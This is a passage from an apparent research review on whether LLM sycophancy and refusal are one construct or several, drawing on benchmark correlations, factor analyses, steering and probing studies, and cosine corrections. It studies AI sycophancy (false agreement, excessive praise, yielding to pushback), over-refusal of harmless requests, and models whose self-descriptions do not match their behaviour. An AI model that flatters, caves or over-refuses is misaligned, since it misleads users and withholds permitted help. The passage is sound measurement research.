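| Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Classifier | Truthfulness |
| TruthfulQA | Truthful answers | Text similarity | Truthfulness |

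The factors coincide exactly with the scoring methods. The four benchmarks scored by a language model belong to one factor, the two scored by string matching, which looks for set phrases, belong to another, and the two scored by other automatic methods belong to the third. A random split of the eight benchmarks into one group of four and two pairs would have a 1 in 210 chance of producing this match.

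The factors match the benchmarks' content less well. Five of the benchmarks test refusal of harmful requests, but they are spread over all three factors. Do-Not-Answer, for example, shares a factor with TruthfulQA and not with HarmBench.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues do not discuss this overlap, but they say that their factor names summarize a pattern of loadings and do not necessarily refer to validated constructs. Their check on individual prompts doesn't resolve the question, because it uses the same scores.

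A judge that lowers every model's score by the same amount wouldn't change the correlations between measures. A scoring method can create a factor only if its errors are larger for some models than for others. String matching could do this if some models refuse in unusual words, because it would count those refusals as compliance on both AdvBench and Health-ORSC. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) found that a keyword-based refusal classifier would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings that came from a language-model judge.

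Differences in scoring probably don't explain all of these correlations. The benchmarks' content alone could plausibly explain the .89 correlation between HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, as well as their negative correlations with OR-Bench-Hard. The case for separating contextual harm from refusal strictness is weaker, because those two factors correlate at .65 and are measured with different scoring tools. Researchers could test whether the two are distinct by scoring all the saved answers again with one judge.

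### Refusal benchmarks that disagree

A broader comparison found much less agreement about refusal. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They dropped four because the best models barely outscored the average one, and another four because scores depended on following an answer format. They grouped the remaining 48 by the concept each was supposed to measure.

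Benchmarks of the same capability, such as reasoning or knowledge, ranked the models fairly consistently, but correlations among refusal benchmarks varied widely and were often close to zero or negative. This is compatible with the .89 correlation from the other study, because the refusal benchmarks here were more mixed and included attempts to trick models into complying (jailbreaks), requests in other languages and a multiple-choice test.

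The multiple-choice test, from the benchmark SG-Bench, correlated at about .50 with two reasoning tests and clustered with other multiple-choice benchmarks. Someone who averaged it with HarmBench under the label "refusal" would commit the jingle fallacy.

Desai and colleagues also found that models which refused more harmful requests answered fewer harmless ones, with an average correlation of -.42. The average was -.48 when they used a different judge for four of the benchmarks. In the simple model above, -.42 would mean that strictness accounts for 71% of the variance and discernment for 29%.

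In another test, they compared how well one shared trait and two separate traits predicted each model's responses to individual prompts. Using separate traits improved predictions more for refusal and over-refusal than for any other pair of concepts. However, their shared-trait model cannot represent a negative relation between two concepts. They reversed the scores on privacy and unsafe-behavior benchmarks to address this, but do not report doing so for over-refusal. Separate traits may therefore have helped largely because refusal and over-refusal scores are negatively related.

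Desai and colleagues compared the influence of concept and scoring format on correlations among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal. They predicted each pair's correlation from whether the two benchmarks shared a concept and whether they shared a format. The coefficient was .275 for format and .138 for concept. When they grouped the formats into just two categories, language-model judges and everything else, the coefficient was .526 for format and slightly negative for concept.

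These coefficients are hard to interpret because format and concept overlap heavily in this set. Every benchmark with a language-model judge measures refusal, and the only other refusal benchmark is the multiple-choice test. Reasoning and comprehension benchmarks often share a format, and capable models tend to do well on both, so the analysis can count an effect of general capability as an effect of format.

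Social bias benchmarks provide a cleaner comparison, closer to a multitrait-multimethod matrix, because several measure both gender and race bias. The average correlation between gender and race scores from the same benchmark was .72 higher than the average correlation between scores for the same kind of bias from different benchmarks. Researchers studying sycophancy or refusal should expect similar effects.

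### Why seven models are not enough

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines safety benchmarks for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. In one benchmark, R-Judge, a model reads records of an agent's actions and judges whether they are unsafe. Another, AgentHarm, tests whether the model itself carries out harmful tasks.

Across 18 models, completing less of the harmful tasks had almost no correlation with recognizing harmless records as harmless (rank correlation +.02). Among the first seven models, the correlation was -.64. Those that completed less of the harmful tasks also recognized fewer harmless records, which looked like the familiar trade-off between caution and over-caution.

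Fisher's formula gives the early result a 95% confidence interval of about -.94 to .22. Wang and colleagues also drew random sets of seven from the 18 models, and a quarter of these sets gave a correlation of at least .50, positive or negative. Chance would produce about that many if the true correlation were zero. With all 18 models, the interval still runs from about -.45 to .48, so the larger study doesn't show that the two measures are unrelated.

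Gringras tested even fewer models (six) but scored far more responses (60,112), using benchmarks of social bias, truthfulness, over-refusal and sycophancy. Each model answered directly and through three kinds of scaffold, software that manages how a model works on a task. Gringras then estimated a generalizability coefficient, the share of the variance in models' average safety scores that would persist with other benchmarks and scaffolds of the same kind.

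The coefficient was .25, with a 95% interval from 0 to .88. If the true value were near 0, a model's average would barely predict its rank on other safety benchmarks, whereas at .88 it would predict that rank well. The interval is so wide because only five models had complete data. More answers from the same models would make each model's score more precise, but they can't show how models in general differ. Human studies with thousands of people and few trials have the opposite problem, since they sample many people but measure each one imprecisely.

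### Little evidence on sycophancy

None of the eight benchmarks that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use measures sycophancy. Desai and colleagues use one sycophancy benchmark, which they group with tests of hazardous knowledge and other risks as "unsafe behavior". Gringras also uses only one, so none of these studies can show whether different forms of sycophancy correlate.

The most direct comparison comes from syco-bench, an online benchmark with four tests, one of which measures how far a model plays along with delusional statements. Syco-bench correlates the four scores across models and describes the relationships as "generally weak". It suggests that each test may capture a fairly independent aspect of sycophancy, or that some tests may not match its concept of sycophancy. Noise, differences between the tests' formats and a small or uniform set of models could also weaken the correlations.

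*Don't Blame The Preferences* uses three sycophancy benchmarks to track how models change during training, rather than to compare finished models. The benchmarks test different forms of sycophancy, but they also use different formats. The opinion test offers two options, while judges grade free answers in the other two tests. If the three scores correlated weakly across models, nobody could tell whether the forms of sycophancy or the formats were responsible.

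A single sycophancy benchmark can combine different behaviors. *SycEval* reports that three models changed their answers under pushback in 58% of cases. About three-quarters of those changes were from a wrong answer to a correct one, which many people would not call sycophancy. The models' overall rates ranged only from 57% to 62%, so there was little variation to correlate with another measure.

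*SycEval* also reports that models give in more when the objection comes before their answer rather than after. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* shows that timing is not the only difference, because among the mildest objections, only the early ones name a specific alternative answer. When the researchers made the late objections name one too, models adopted the user's answer more often, by 49 percentage points for one model but only 14 for another. When early and late objections matched in whether they named an answer, models gave in more to the late ones in three of five tests.

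The position of a formatting instruction also mattered. The researchers moved a request to answer with a single letter from the pushback to the original question and changed its wording slightly. On the same 36 questions, one model's rate of giving in then rose by 19 points and another's fell by 8. Such details can affect the correlation between benchmarks because they don't shift all models equally, and so can change which model looks more sycophantic.

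### Factors in ratings of conversations

*The Social Sycophancy Scale* has a clear factor structure, but the analysis treated each person's ratings as a case, rather than each model. In three studies, 877 people each read one conversation between a user and a chatbot, then rated the chatbot. The final eight items formed three factors, which the researchers call uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. In the second study, correlations between the factors ranged from .27 to .62.

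These correlations describe how ratings vary across readers and conversations. A reader who dislikes a chatbot may rate it as both more flattering and more eager to please, which is a halo effect. The later studies also included conversations in which models were instructed to be either highly sycophantic or not. If those instructions raise two facets by 1.5 standard deviations each, the facets will correlate at .36 overall even if they are unrelated within each group. Models without such instructions might show a quite different pattern.

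The scale shows that readers distinguish the facets. They associated excitement with favorable views of the chatbot and obsequiousness with unfavorable ones, while the associations for uncritical agreement were ambiguous. This is a good reason to report the facets separately when studying how people experience chatbots.

Using one judge for several ratings creates a similar problem. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) reports a correlation of .40 between sycophancy and untruthfulness over 8,830 responses from Gemini models. The same judge gave both ratings in a single step, and 94% of the truthfulness ratings were the lowest possible. The researchers therefore interpret the correlation as a pattern within one evaluator's ratings, not as an independently verified link between sycophancy and untruthfulness.

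### Consistent self-descriptions that don't match behavior

High reliability does not solve these problems. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 questionnaire items about typical chatbot behavior, including sycophantic agreement and over-refusal. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times. The answers formed five factors, and models' scores on each factor correlated at .965 or higher between runs.

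To check these self-descriptions, Contreras collected 2,500 responses to ordinary requests, and 151 people rated a sample of them. The average correlation between a model's description of itself and the human ratings was .09, with an interval from -.07 to .18. For guardedness, which includes refusing ambiguous requests, it was -.14. The ratings of guardedness had a reliability of .62, so people could see real differences between models that the self-descriptions did not reflect. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, while people rated it nearly two standard deviations above average.

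Verbosity was a partial exception, with a correlation of .40, though its interval included zero. The overall pattern resembles the gap between questionnaires and tasks in impulsivity research, but unreliable self-reports cannot explain it here.

Using language models as judges may hide a gap between how models describe themselves and how they behave. On responsiveness, a broad factor covering how adaptable and engaged an assistant is, self-descriptions correlated at .53 with ratings by language models but only .18 with ratings by people. The difference was barely significant, but it is a reason to compare models' ratings with human ones before treating agreement between models as evidence of validity.

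### Related models are not independent cases

Models from the same developer often share training data and methods, so they aren't independent of each other. The 192 models that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested include 36 from Alibaba's Qwen family, and two entries in their list seem to be the same model under different names.

Related models reduce the amount of information in a sample. Suppose that n models come from families of m models each, and that differences between families account for a share f of the variance in one score and g in another. If the two scores are unrelated, their correlation is about as uncertain as it would be with this many independent models:

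effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × f × g)

With 134 models in families of about seven, the effective number of models is 54 if f and g are both .50, and 28 if both are .80. A standard confidence interval would then be much too narrow.

For example, *SWAY* (2026) measured the sycophancy of six models on personal dilemmas, using 12 ways of wording the user's view. In 11 of the 12, all three Claude models scored lower than the Llama, Mistral and Gemma models. Scores from most pairs of wordings would therefore correlate across the six models, largely because Anthropic's models differ from the rest.

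Desai and colleagues allow for this by resampling whole families when they calculate confidence intervals. Wang and colleagues repeat their analysis leaving out one developer at a time. Their correlation of +.02 then ranges from -.22 to +.39, so it depends heavily on which developers they include.

### Capable models can look safer or less safe

General capability affects many safety scores, and it can create or hide a correlation between them. Researchers can estimate the correlation that remains among equally capable models with the standard formula for a partial correlation, where g is a measure of capability:

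adjusted r = (r(X,Y) − r(X,g) × r(Y,g)) / √((1 − r(X,g)²) × (1 − r(Y,g)²))

Suppose that two sycophancy tests correlate at .30 and that each correlates at -.50 with capability. Adjusting for capability reduces the correlation between the tests to .07. But if the tests are uncorrelated, and capability correlates at .50 with one and -.50 with the other, the same adjustment raises their correlation to .33.

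Across language models, Wang and colleagues found that scores on knowledge tests correlated at +.60 with success on ordinary agent tasks, but at -.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. The second correlation shrank to -.16 in a larger set of models, although the change could be due to chance.

Some scoring rules mix capability with safety. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a model can score well by being incompetent. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest safety score of the 18 models, although it was second to last on difficult science questions. On BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, poor reasoning can instead lower a model's accuracy score. BBQ asks questions that the text leaves open, such as which of two people is strong, and a model may guess wrongly because it reasons poorly rather than because it is biased.

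Capability also complicates tests of whether models give in to pushback. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) counts only the questions a model first answered correctly, to avoid confusing sycophancy with ignorance. This helps, but some correct answers are lucky guesses. On questions with four options, a model that knows 40% of the answers and guesses the rest gets 55% right, and more than a quarter of its correct answers are guesses. For a model that knows 90%, under 3% are guesses. If models abandon guesses more readily than knowledge, the weaker model will look more sycophantic even if both are equally deferential.

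In that study, however, each model tended to change its answers sycophantically more often in languages where it was more accurate, although each correlation rests on only six languages. Adjusting for capability is therefore better than assuming that it makes models less sycophantic. But knowledge tests measure capability imperfectly, and the adjustment can remove part of what the safety benchmark should measure, if that includes better discernment.

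### Noise from wording

Running the same prompt more than once often adds little information about how models differ. With HarmBench's 296 prompts, random variation in a model's answers gives its score a standard error of at most 2.9 percentage points. If models' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the reliability is at least .98.

Different wording can change the scores far more. In *SWAY*, Claude Opus scored .50 when the user put a view as a firm instruction and .00 when the user put it as a question. Llama was more sycophantic than Gemma with one plain statement (.64 against .42) but less so with one kind of question (.20 against .38). In the questionnaire study, how the 25 models ranked on direct statements was unrelated to how they ranked on short scenarios about the same tendencies, with an average correlation of -.07. Each tendency had only five scenarios, so some of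 the disagreement may be noise. *Towards a science of evals for sycophancy* also attributes unreliable sycophancy measurements partly to models' sensitivity to changes in the input.

Gringras compared multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same questions. Models looked about 20 percentage points less sycophantic on the open-ended versions, but the two versions were also scored differently. One scaffold, which removed the answer options from most of the prompts it passed on, made Opus 4.6 look 17 points more sycophantic and Llama 4 look 19 points less sycophantic.

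As with the Stroop task, the corrected correlation depends on which reliability researchers use. Suppose that two sycophancy tests correlate at .20 across models. If each has a reliability of .97 when researchers repeat identical prompts, the corrected correlation is .21, and the tests appear to measure different things. If reworded versions of each test correlate at only .40, the corrected correlation is .50. Researchers who study sycophancy in general, rather than reactions to particular sentences, should use the estimate based on rewording.

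## Can evidence from inside a model show that a behavior is several things?

Correlations across models cannot show how any one model produces a behavior, but when a developer publishes a model's parameters, researchers can look inside it for separate mechanisms. A language model processes text in a series of layers. After each layer, it has a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or part of a word). These numbers carry information about the text so far and what the model is likely to write next.

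### Directions, cosines and steering

To find out how a model represents a behavior such as praise, researchers collect some texts that contain it and others that don't. They average the activations over each set, at a chosen layer and token, and subtract:

direction = average activations with the behavior − average activations without it

This difference in means is a list of numbers as long as the activations. It works like an arrow that points from texts without praise toward texts with it. Researchers compare two such arrows, v and w, by the cosine of the angle between them:

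cosine = (v · w) / (length of v × length of w)

Here v · w is the sum of the products of matching numbers. A cosine of 1 means the arrows point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. A cosine is much like a correlation, but researchers calculate it over the thousands of activations in one model instead of over people or models. Gemma-2-9B, a small model from Google, has 3,584 activations per token at each layer. Two arrows drawn at random in that many dimensions nearly always have a cosine between -.05 and .05.

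Cosines describe how a model represents two behaviors, but not whether it uses those representations when it writes. Researchers test that by steering, which means adding a direction to the activations while the model works:

new activations = old activations + strength × direction

A model shows a double dissociation if adding the praise direction increases flattery but not giving in, and adding the direction for giving in increases giving in but not flattery.

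### Agreement and praise in one model

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct attempt to split sycophancy this way. It compares three behaviors. In false agreement, the model repeats a user's wrong claim, such as 18 − 12 = 5. In genuine agreement, it repeats a correct claim. In praise, it tells the user something like "You are brilliant". The users introduced themselves as professors, so praise for simple subtraction would clearly be excessive. The researchers kept only questions that the model reliably answered correctly when the user gave no opinion, to avoid mistaking ignorance for sycophancy.

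In the early layers of the model Qwen3-30B, the directions for false and genuine agreement had a cosine of about .99. The cosine fell to about .07 by layer 25 and rose moderately from layer 30. The direction for praise had a cosine below .2 with both agreement directions at every layer. Four other models showed a similar pattern.

Steering also looked selective. The table shows the average change in the target behavior across layers, in percentage points, followed by the average of the largest change in either of the other two behaviors.

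| Direction | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False agreement | 16.6 / 1.0 | 10.4 / 1.5 | 7.1 / 0.6 |
| Genuine agreement | 8.7 / 0.4 | 4.1 / 0.2 | 7.6 / 2.2 |
| Praise | 9.3 / 0.4 | 3.9 / 0.0 | 38.8 / 7.9 |

Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that the three behaviors are functionally separate, and that sycophancy is a family of behaviors and not a single construct.

### Why a cosine near zero can hide a shared part

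False and genuine agreement differ in whether the model has just written something true. Suppose that the activations contain one component for agreeing and another, at right angles to it, for the truth of the response. The direction for false agreement is then "agreement minus truth", and the direction for genuine agreement is "agreement plus truth". If A and T are the squared lengths of the two components,

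cosine = (A − T) / (A + T)

The fall in cosine from .99 to .07 could reflect a model that keeps a single representation of agreement and adds one for truth. At .99, truth contributes almost nothing to the directions yet, and at .07 the shared agreement component still makes up just over half of each direction's squared length. The researchers leave open how false agreement relates to honesty and deception.

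The study's design is a simpler explanation for the low cosines for praise. The researchers wrote the responses and added praise independently of whether the response agreed with the user. When they averaged the activations, agreement was equally common with and without praise, so it canceled out of the praise direction. Any two features that a model can distinguish, such as language and politeness, would tend to give a low cosine in this design. If praise and agreement usually occur together in real conversations because both come from a tendency to please, the design removes that connection before anything is measured.

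The researchers also deleted each behavior's directions from the activations and found that, in later layers, they could still detect the other two behaviors. This adds little to the evidence from the cosines, because deleting one direction barely changes a measurement along another that is nearly at right angles to it.

### When steering only looks selective

Steering is better evidence than geometry because it changes what the model does, but the main experiment had a floor and a ceiling. Because of how the researchers chose the questions, the unsteered model almost never agreed with a false claim and agreed with nearly every true one. Steering could therefore only raise false agreement and lower genuine agreement. A single tendency to agree could produce the same results. Strengthening it would raise false agreement while genuine agreement stayed at its ceiling, and weakening it would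 lower genuine agreement while false agreement stayed at its floor.

The comparison between praise and false agreement avoids this problem, since both had room to rise. But the researchers measured them differently. They scored agreement by the model's answer to the question. For praise, they had the model finish a sentence beginning "you are" and used a classifier to rate the adjective as negative, neutral or positive. So the experiment shows only that steering toward false agreement does not make that adjective more flattering. The model's answers could still become more flattering.

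A harder test gives better evidence that the two kinds of agreement differ. On questions about common misconceptions, the unsteered model agreed with false claims in 49.8% of its responses and with true ones in 6.2%, so both rates could rise or fall. Adding the false-agreement direction raised false agreement by 2.9 points and genuine agreement by 0.1. Adding the genuine-agreement direction raised genuine agreement by 2.9 points and false agreement by 0.9. These effects are small, but a single tendency to agree can't easily explain them, because an increase in that tendency large enough to lift a rate from 6.2% to 9.1% should move a rate near 50% by much more than 0.9 points.

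In longer conversations, where users kept pressing a false belief, the results were mixed. The false-agreement direction made Qwen3-30B give in an average of 0.26 turns earlier, compared with 0.02 for the genuine-agreement direction. On the other measure, the number of times the model changed its position, the effects were closer, at 0.14 and 0.10. A difference of 0.04 changes per conversation is too small to support Vennemeyer and colleagues' claim that sycophancy is not one thing "regardless of the exact definition".

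Two behaviors could share a cause even if steering the representation of either one had no effect on the other. For example, a tendency to please could feed into separate representations of praise and agreement. Testing for a common cause requires finding and changing something earlier in the model's computation.

Other researchers have steered "sycophancy" with a single direction, and Vennemeyer and colleagues accept that this works and can change several forms of sycophancy together. They explain that a direction calculated from mixed examples overlaps with the direction for every behavior in the mixture. For example, if two behaviors have directions of equal length at right angles, the sum has a cosine of .71 with each. Steering with a combined direction can therefore change both behaviors whether or not they have a common cause, so its success is not evidence that they are a single behavior.

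### Does a probe detect the behavior or the prompt?

In a later study, *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) split sycophancy by motive into three "modes": agreeing out of warmth, to win approval, or to avoid conflict. They instructed Gemma-2-9B to play a person of each kind, and a neutral person, in the same 948 situations involving social pressure. In one situation, a respected doctor praises a patient who has private concerns about her treatment. All three sycophantic characters accept the praise without raising the concerns.

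Another language model, given only the replies, identified which of five characters had written them in 57.8% of cases, compared with 20% for guessing. The fifth character was a control told to resist social pressure. A clustering method sorted the internal activations of the model that wrote the replies by character without error. So did linear probes, which are simple classifiers that separate activations with a flat boundary.

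Jain and colleagues interpret the gap as evidence that the model has distinct internal states behind similar behavior. But the judge saw the replies, whereas the researchers recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The prompt included a description of the character, worded identically in all 948 situations. The researchers also subtracted the activations for the neutral character in the same situation, which leaves mainly the effect of the different descriptions. A person could also sort the prompts perfectly by reading these descriptions, so the probe may have detected only the descriptions.

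A version without characters produced the differences with situations written to invite one mode or another. Probes identified the mode with 96.7% accuracy at layer 18. But the situations also differed in wording, and the researchers concede that the probes may be using regularities in the text. When they removed a constant difference between the two versions and tested probes across them, accuracy reached 81.7% at layer 22, compared with 33% for guessing. Something therefore carries over from the described characters to the situations. It could be a mode of sycophancy or a topic such as conflict, which appears in both the description of the conflict-avoidant character and the situations meant to provoke conflict avoidance.

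Perfect separation is easy to achieve in a space with thousands of dimensions. With 3,584 activations, a flat boundary can separate almost any 64 prompts into two groups, even if the prompts are grouped at random. Testing on new prompts guards against this, but not against a difference in wording between the groups that also appears in the new prompts. Xu, Wang and Zhu (2026), in *Question, Then Affirm*, could tell their three prompt conditions apart even at layer 1 and concluded that separation alone cannot explain refusal.

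The rest of the evidence from Jain and colleagues looks more like unity and diversity than three separate mechanisms. The modes share a dominant direction and differ in less prominent ones. They also rely on mostly the same attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Of 96 heads tested, 26 mattered more for the warm mode than for the other two, and none mattered specifically for either of the others. Removing a mode's main directions had little effect on the model's next word, at most about 6% of the effect of erasing the whole layer. Jain and colleagues did not try to steer the model from one mode to another, which would be a more direct test.

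### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models refuse requests for many reasons. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated directions for 11 kinds of refusal in three models. Some kinds concerned hate speech, crime or professional advice. Others concerned requests that were incomplete, that no one could answer, or that treated the model as a person with a body.

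In Gemma-2-9B, the cosines between these directions were typically .4 to .6. They ranged from .92 for hate speech and help with crimes to -.06 for incomplete requests and a set meant to capture over-refusal. The directions formed two clusters, one for safety and content policy and the other for requests that were unclear or that the model could not fulfill.

Yet strengthening any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect on whether the model refused. At the highest strength, Gemma refused at least 92% of both harmful and harmless prompts whichever direction the researchers used. This similarity is partly a ceiling effect. At a moderate strength, Gemma refused 82% of the harmless test prompts with the direction for professional advice but 38% with the one for incomplete requests. More informatively, the directions produced a similar trade-off, with refusals of harmful and harmless prompts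 rising together. Joad and colleagues compare this to a single control knob.

The directions differed more in the reasons the models gave for refusing. With the direction for requests that treat the model as a person, Gemma cited its own nature or limits in every refusal. With the direction for incomplete requests, 76% of its refusals cited an unclear request. The pattern was weaker in the other models. For example, Llama most often cited safety with the direction for requests that treat the model as a person.

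To explain why different directions act alike, the researchers used sparse autoencoders, which describe each activation as a combination of a few simpler features drawn from a large set. For each of 11 kinds of refusal, they listed the 1,000 features most often active on refused harmful prompts relative to answered harmless ones. At each of three layers, between 878 and 893 features were on all 11 lists. They describe a shared core of refusal features plus others specific to a type or style.

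The size of this core is uncertain. If far fewer than 1,000 features respond to these prompts, much of each list consists of features unrelated to refusal, and the same unrelated features could fill every list. The steering results and the shared features are still both evidence of a common core.

### Correcting a cosine for noise

Joad and colleagues estimated each direction from 32 prompts of one kind and 32 harmless ones. Averages over so few prompts contain error, and error shrinks cosines for the same reason that it shrinks correlations. In thousands of dimensions, random errors are almost at right angles to the true directions and to one another. They barely change v · w but make both arrows longer, so the cosine falls. If ρ is the share of an estimated direction's squared length that comes from the true direction,

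observed cosine = true cosine × √(ρ of v × ρ of w)

To estimate ρ, researchers can calculate the same direction from two separate halves of the prompts. The true cosine between the halves is 1, so the observed split-half cosine equals ρ. This gives a counterpart to Spearman's correction:

corrected cosine = observed cosine / √(split-half cosine of v × split-half cosine of w)

Each half should contain as many prompts as the researchers used to compute each direction they want to compare. If each half has only half that many, and the directions computed from the two halves have a cosine of c, then ρ for the full set is 2c / (1 + c).

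Joad and colleagues report figures that allow a check of this formula. They estimated one direction by comparing refused harmful prompts with answered harmless ones, and a second by comparing refused harmless prompts with answered harmless ones. Repeated estimates of the first direction had an average cosine of .92 with each other, and those of the second .77. The average cosine between the two directions was about .10, which the formula corrects to .12. When they first averaged the repeated estimates of each direction, which removes much of the noise, the cosine was also about .12.

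This low value again shows how hard it is to separate a behavior from its prompts. Both directions point from answers to refusals, so they should agree if both measure refusal. But the first also points from harmless to harmful requests, and that difference seems to dominate it. The researchers also regard the first direction as specific to the contrast between harmful and harmless requests rather than as a general refusal direction.

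Noise does not explain why the cosines among the 11 kinds of refusal are only .4 to .6. Repeated estimates for a single kind had average cosines of .97 to .99, so correcting for noise would raise a cosine of .50 only to about .52. The averages are somewhat too high for the smallest sets of prompts, because the samples behind the repeated estimates overlap. There were only about 50 prompts on hate speech, for example, so any two samples of 32 share at least 14.

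### Shared comparisons and a missing control

A shared comparison set pushes cosines upward. For 10 of the 11 kinds of refusal, Joad and colleagues drew the harmless prompts from the same pool. Let r and s be the average activations for two kinds of refusal and b the average for the harmless prompts, all measured from a common center. The two directions are r − b and s − b. If r, s and b are unrelated and equally long, each direction has a squared length of 2b², while their product is b², so

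cosine = b² / 2b² = .50

Three unrelated sets of prompts would thus give a cosine of .50, which is about what the researchers typically found. The kinds of refusal may still be related, but a cosine of .50 is not evidence that they are half the same. Random error in a shared comparison average also raises the cosine, because the same error is part of both directions.

The researchers checked in two ways whether topic was also an influence. Each kind of refusal covered many topics, so no single topic can explain its direction. They also rewrote prompts to keep the topic but invite a different kind of refusal. In one of six cases, this raised the number of refusals citing the model's limits from 6 to 26 out of 50. In the other five, the change ranged from a fall of 3 to a rise of 7, which could be due to chance.

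To judge whether a cosine is low, researchers need to know the cosine between two measures that everyone accepts as the same behavior. Both teams calculated something close to this but did not use it as a standard for their main results. Vennemeyer and colleagues estimated one direction from arithmetic questions and another from general factual claims, and the cosine between them was .68. Joad and colleagues compared refused harmful prompts with answered harmless ones in two collections and got an average cosine of .70. The same behavior can therefore give a cosine of only about .7 when the material changes.

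These figures resemble a test's reliability across different wordings. Against a standard of .7, a cosine of .07 between false and genuine agreement is still low. A cosine of .5 between two kinds of refusal is much weaker evidence that they are separate, since dividing it by .7 to adjust for imperfect reliability gives .71. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different models and layers.

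### Refusals with their own comparisons

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, used separate comparison prompts for each kind of refusal rather than a shared set. They wrote 213 sets of four prompts with the same topic and similar wording. In each set, one prompt asks for something the model cannot know, such as a fictional character's phone number, and another asks for something it should not provide, such as a private individual's number. Each has its own answerable counterpart, such as a question about the number of the Library of Congress or of an apartment building's management office.

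In six models, the directions for the two kinds of refusal had a cosine of .70 to .79 at the layer where they were most alike. By the standard of .7, they are about as similar as two measures of the same behavior. Choosing that layer favors this result. The design may favor it too, because the instructions for writing both kinds of counterpart recommended public institutions. The two directions may therefore be similar partly because both reflect the difference between asking about a person and asking about an institution.

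The researchers also split each direction, scaled to a length of 1, into a shared part and a remainder. The shared part had a length of .92 to .95, or 85% to 90% of the direction's squared length. This is the same evidence as the cosine in another form, because the length is always √((1 + c)/2), where c is the cosine between the two directions. Even directions at right angles would have a shared part of length .71.

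Results from probes were less symmetrical. Probes trained to tell safety refusals from their counterparts also classified 81% to 86% of the knowledge prompts correctly, but those trained on knowledge refusals classified only 58% to 63% of the safety prompts correctly, where guessing gives 50%. Son and colleagues infer that safety refusals depend more on the shared part. The knowledge probes may instead have learned an easy cue, such as an invented name, that doesn't help recognize safety problems. That would produce the same asymmetry even if one mechanism generated both kinds of refusal.

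A direction for the part specific to knowledge refusals separated them clearly from safety refusals only in the last layers. In those layers, the words associated with the shared part included "sorry" and "regret", while the words that distinguished the two kinds included "presently" for knowledge and "illegal" and "privacy" for safety. The researchers propose that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies the grounds. This fits the finding by Joad and colleagues that the directions they studied differ mainly in the style of refusal. The late separation may be partly an artifact, because the measure does not adjust for the size of the activations, which usually grows from layer to layer.

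Son and colleagues caution that the remainder need not be an independent causal mechanism. They illustrate its effect with one matched pair of prompts. Strengthening the knowledge-specific part led the model to cite missing information, while strengthening the safety-specific part led it to cite safety. This is evidence about the reasons a model gives when it refuses, but it doesn't establish whether separate mechanisms determine when it refuses.

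## What should a study show before it calls sycophancy or refusal non-unitary?

Neither correlations across models nor evidence from inside one model is enough by itself to show that sycophancy or refusal is more than one construct. How much evidence researchers should ask for depends partly on the consequences of wrongly splitting a construct and of wrongly treating several as one.

### What a wrong split or a wrong merger costs

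A false split gives one thing two names, which is a familiar problem in psychology. *A Fragmented Field*, which analyzes 30 years of records from two large databases, reports that psychologists publish thousands of new constructs and measures every year, use most measures very few times, and are moving further from consensus. Bowling, Sessa and colleagues (2026) report in *Read my lips* that the number of constructs in work psychology has more than doubled since 2013. For example, researchers study bullying, incivility and interpersonal conflict separately, although all three have similar correlations with job satisfaction and well-being. Bowling and colleagues blame measurement error for many such duplicates and call for a temporary moratorium on new constructs.

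Research on romantic relationships may have the same problem. In *Predicting relationship quality with itself?*, Kim, Joel and colleagues (2026) analyzed 34 common measures in two studies with 3,439 people. A single general factor, which they interpret as how people feel about the relationship overall, accounted for most of the variance the measures shared. A researcher who uses trust to predict satisfaction may therefore be using that overall feeling to predict itself. All the measures were self-reports, so the factor could exaggerate how similar the underlying attributes are.

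*Proliferation of measures contributes to advancing psychological science* argues that new measures are a normal result of refining theories, and that researchers need several measures of psychopathy because there are several theories of it. Bowling and colleagues agree that extra constructs can help early on. Personality researchers once studied dependability, prudence and the will to achieve under separate names, then combined them into conscientiousness. Researchers can undo a false split in this way, though it may take decades.

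Wrongly treating several behaviors as one can do harm sooner, because a developer may mistake a fix for one behavior for a fix for all of them. Suppose a model agrees with false claims in 40% of tests and praises users excessively in 40%. New training lowers the first figure to 20% but raises the second to 45%. The average falls from 40% to 32.5%, so the developer could report that sycophancy fell by almost a fifth, even though excessive praise became more common. Vennemeyer and colleagues warn against assuming that an improvement on one measure of sycophancy carries over to others. Jain and colleagues add that two models with the same total score may fail for different reasons and need different fixes.

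### Eight criteria

The criteria in the table are a proposal, not an established standard. Which ones a study must meet depends on whether it claims that models rank differently on two behaviors, that the behaviors have different causes, or that the behaviors should be treated as separate constructs and not combined into a total score.

| Criterion | Concrete test | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Sense and population | State which claim the study makes, and over which models, prompts or checkpoints | Necessary for every claim |
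| Reliability | Repeat each test with new paraphrases, items and judges | Necessary for every claim |
| Two methods | Measure each behavior in at least two ways | Necessary for every claim |
| Corrected correlation | Compare its 95% interval with a bound set in advance | Necessary for claims about rankings |
| Capability and family | Repeat the analysis adjusting for capability and leaving out each developer in turn | Necessary for claims about rankings |
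| Model comparison | Fit one-factor, correlated-factor and general-plus-specific models | Necessary before dropping a total score |
| Outside correlates or training | Show that the behaviors predict different outcomes or respond to different training | One of the two is necessary for separate constructs, and an intervention is necessary for separate causes |
| Internal evidence | Compare the results with those for two measures of one behavior | Strengthens a claim about causes |

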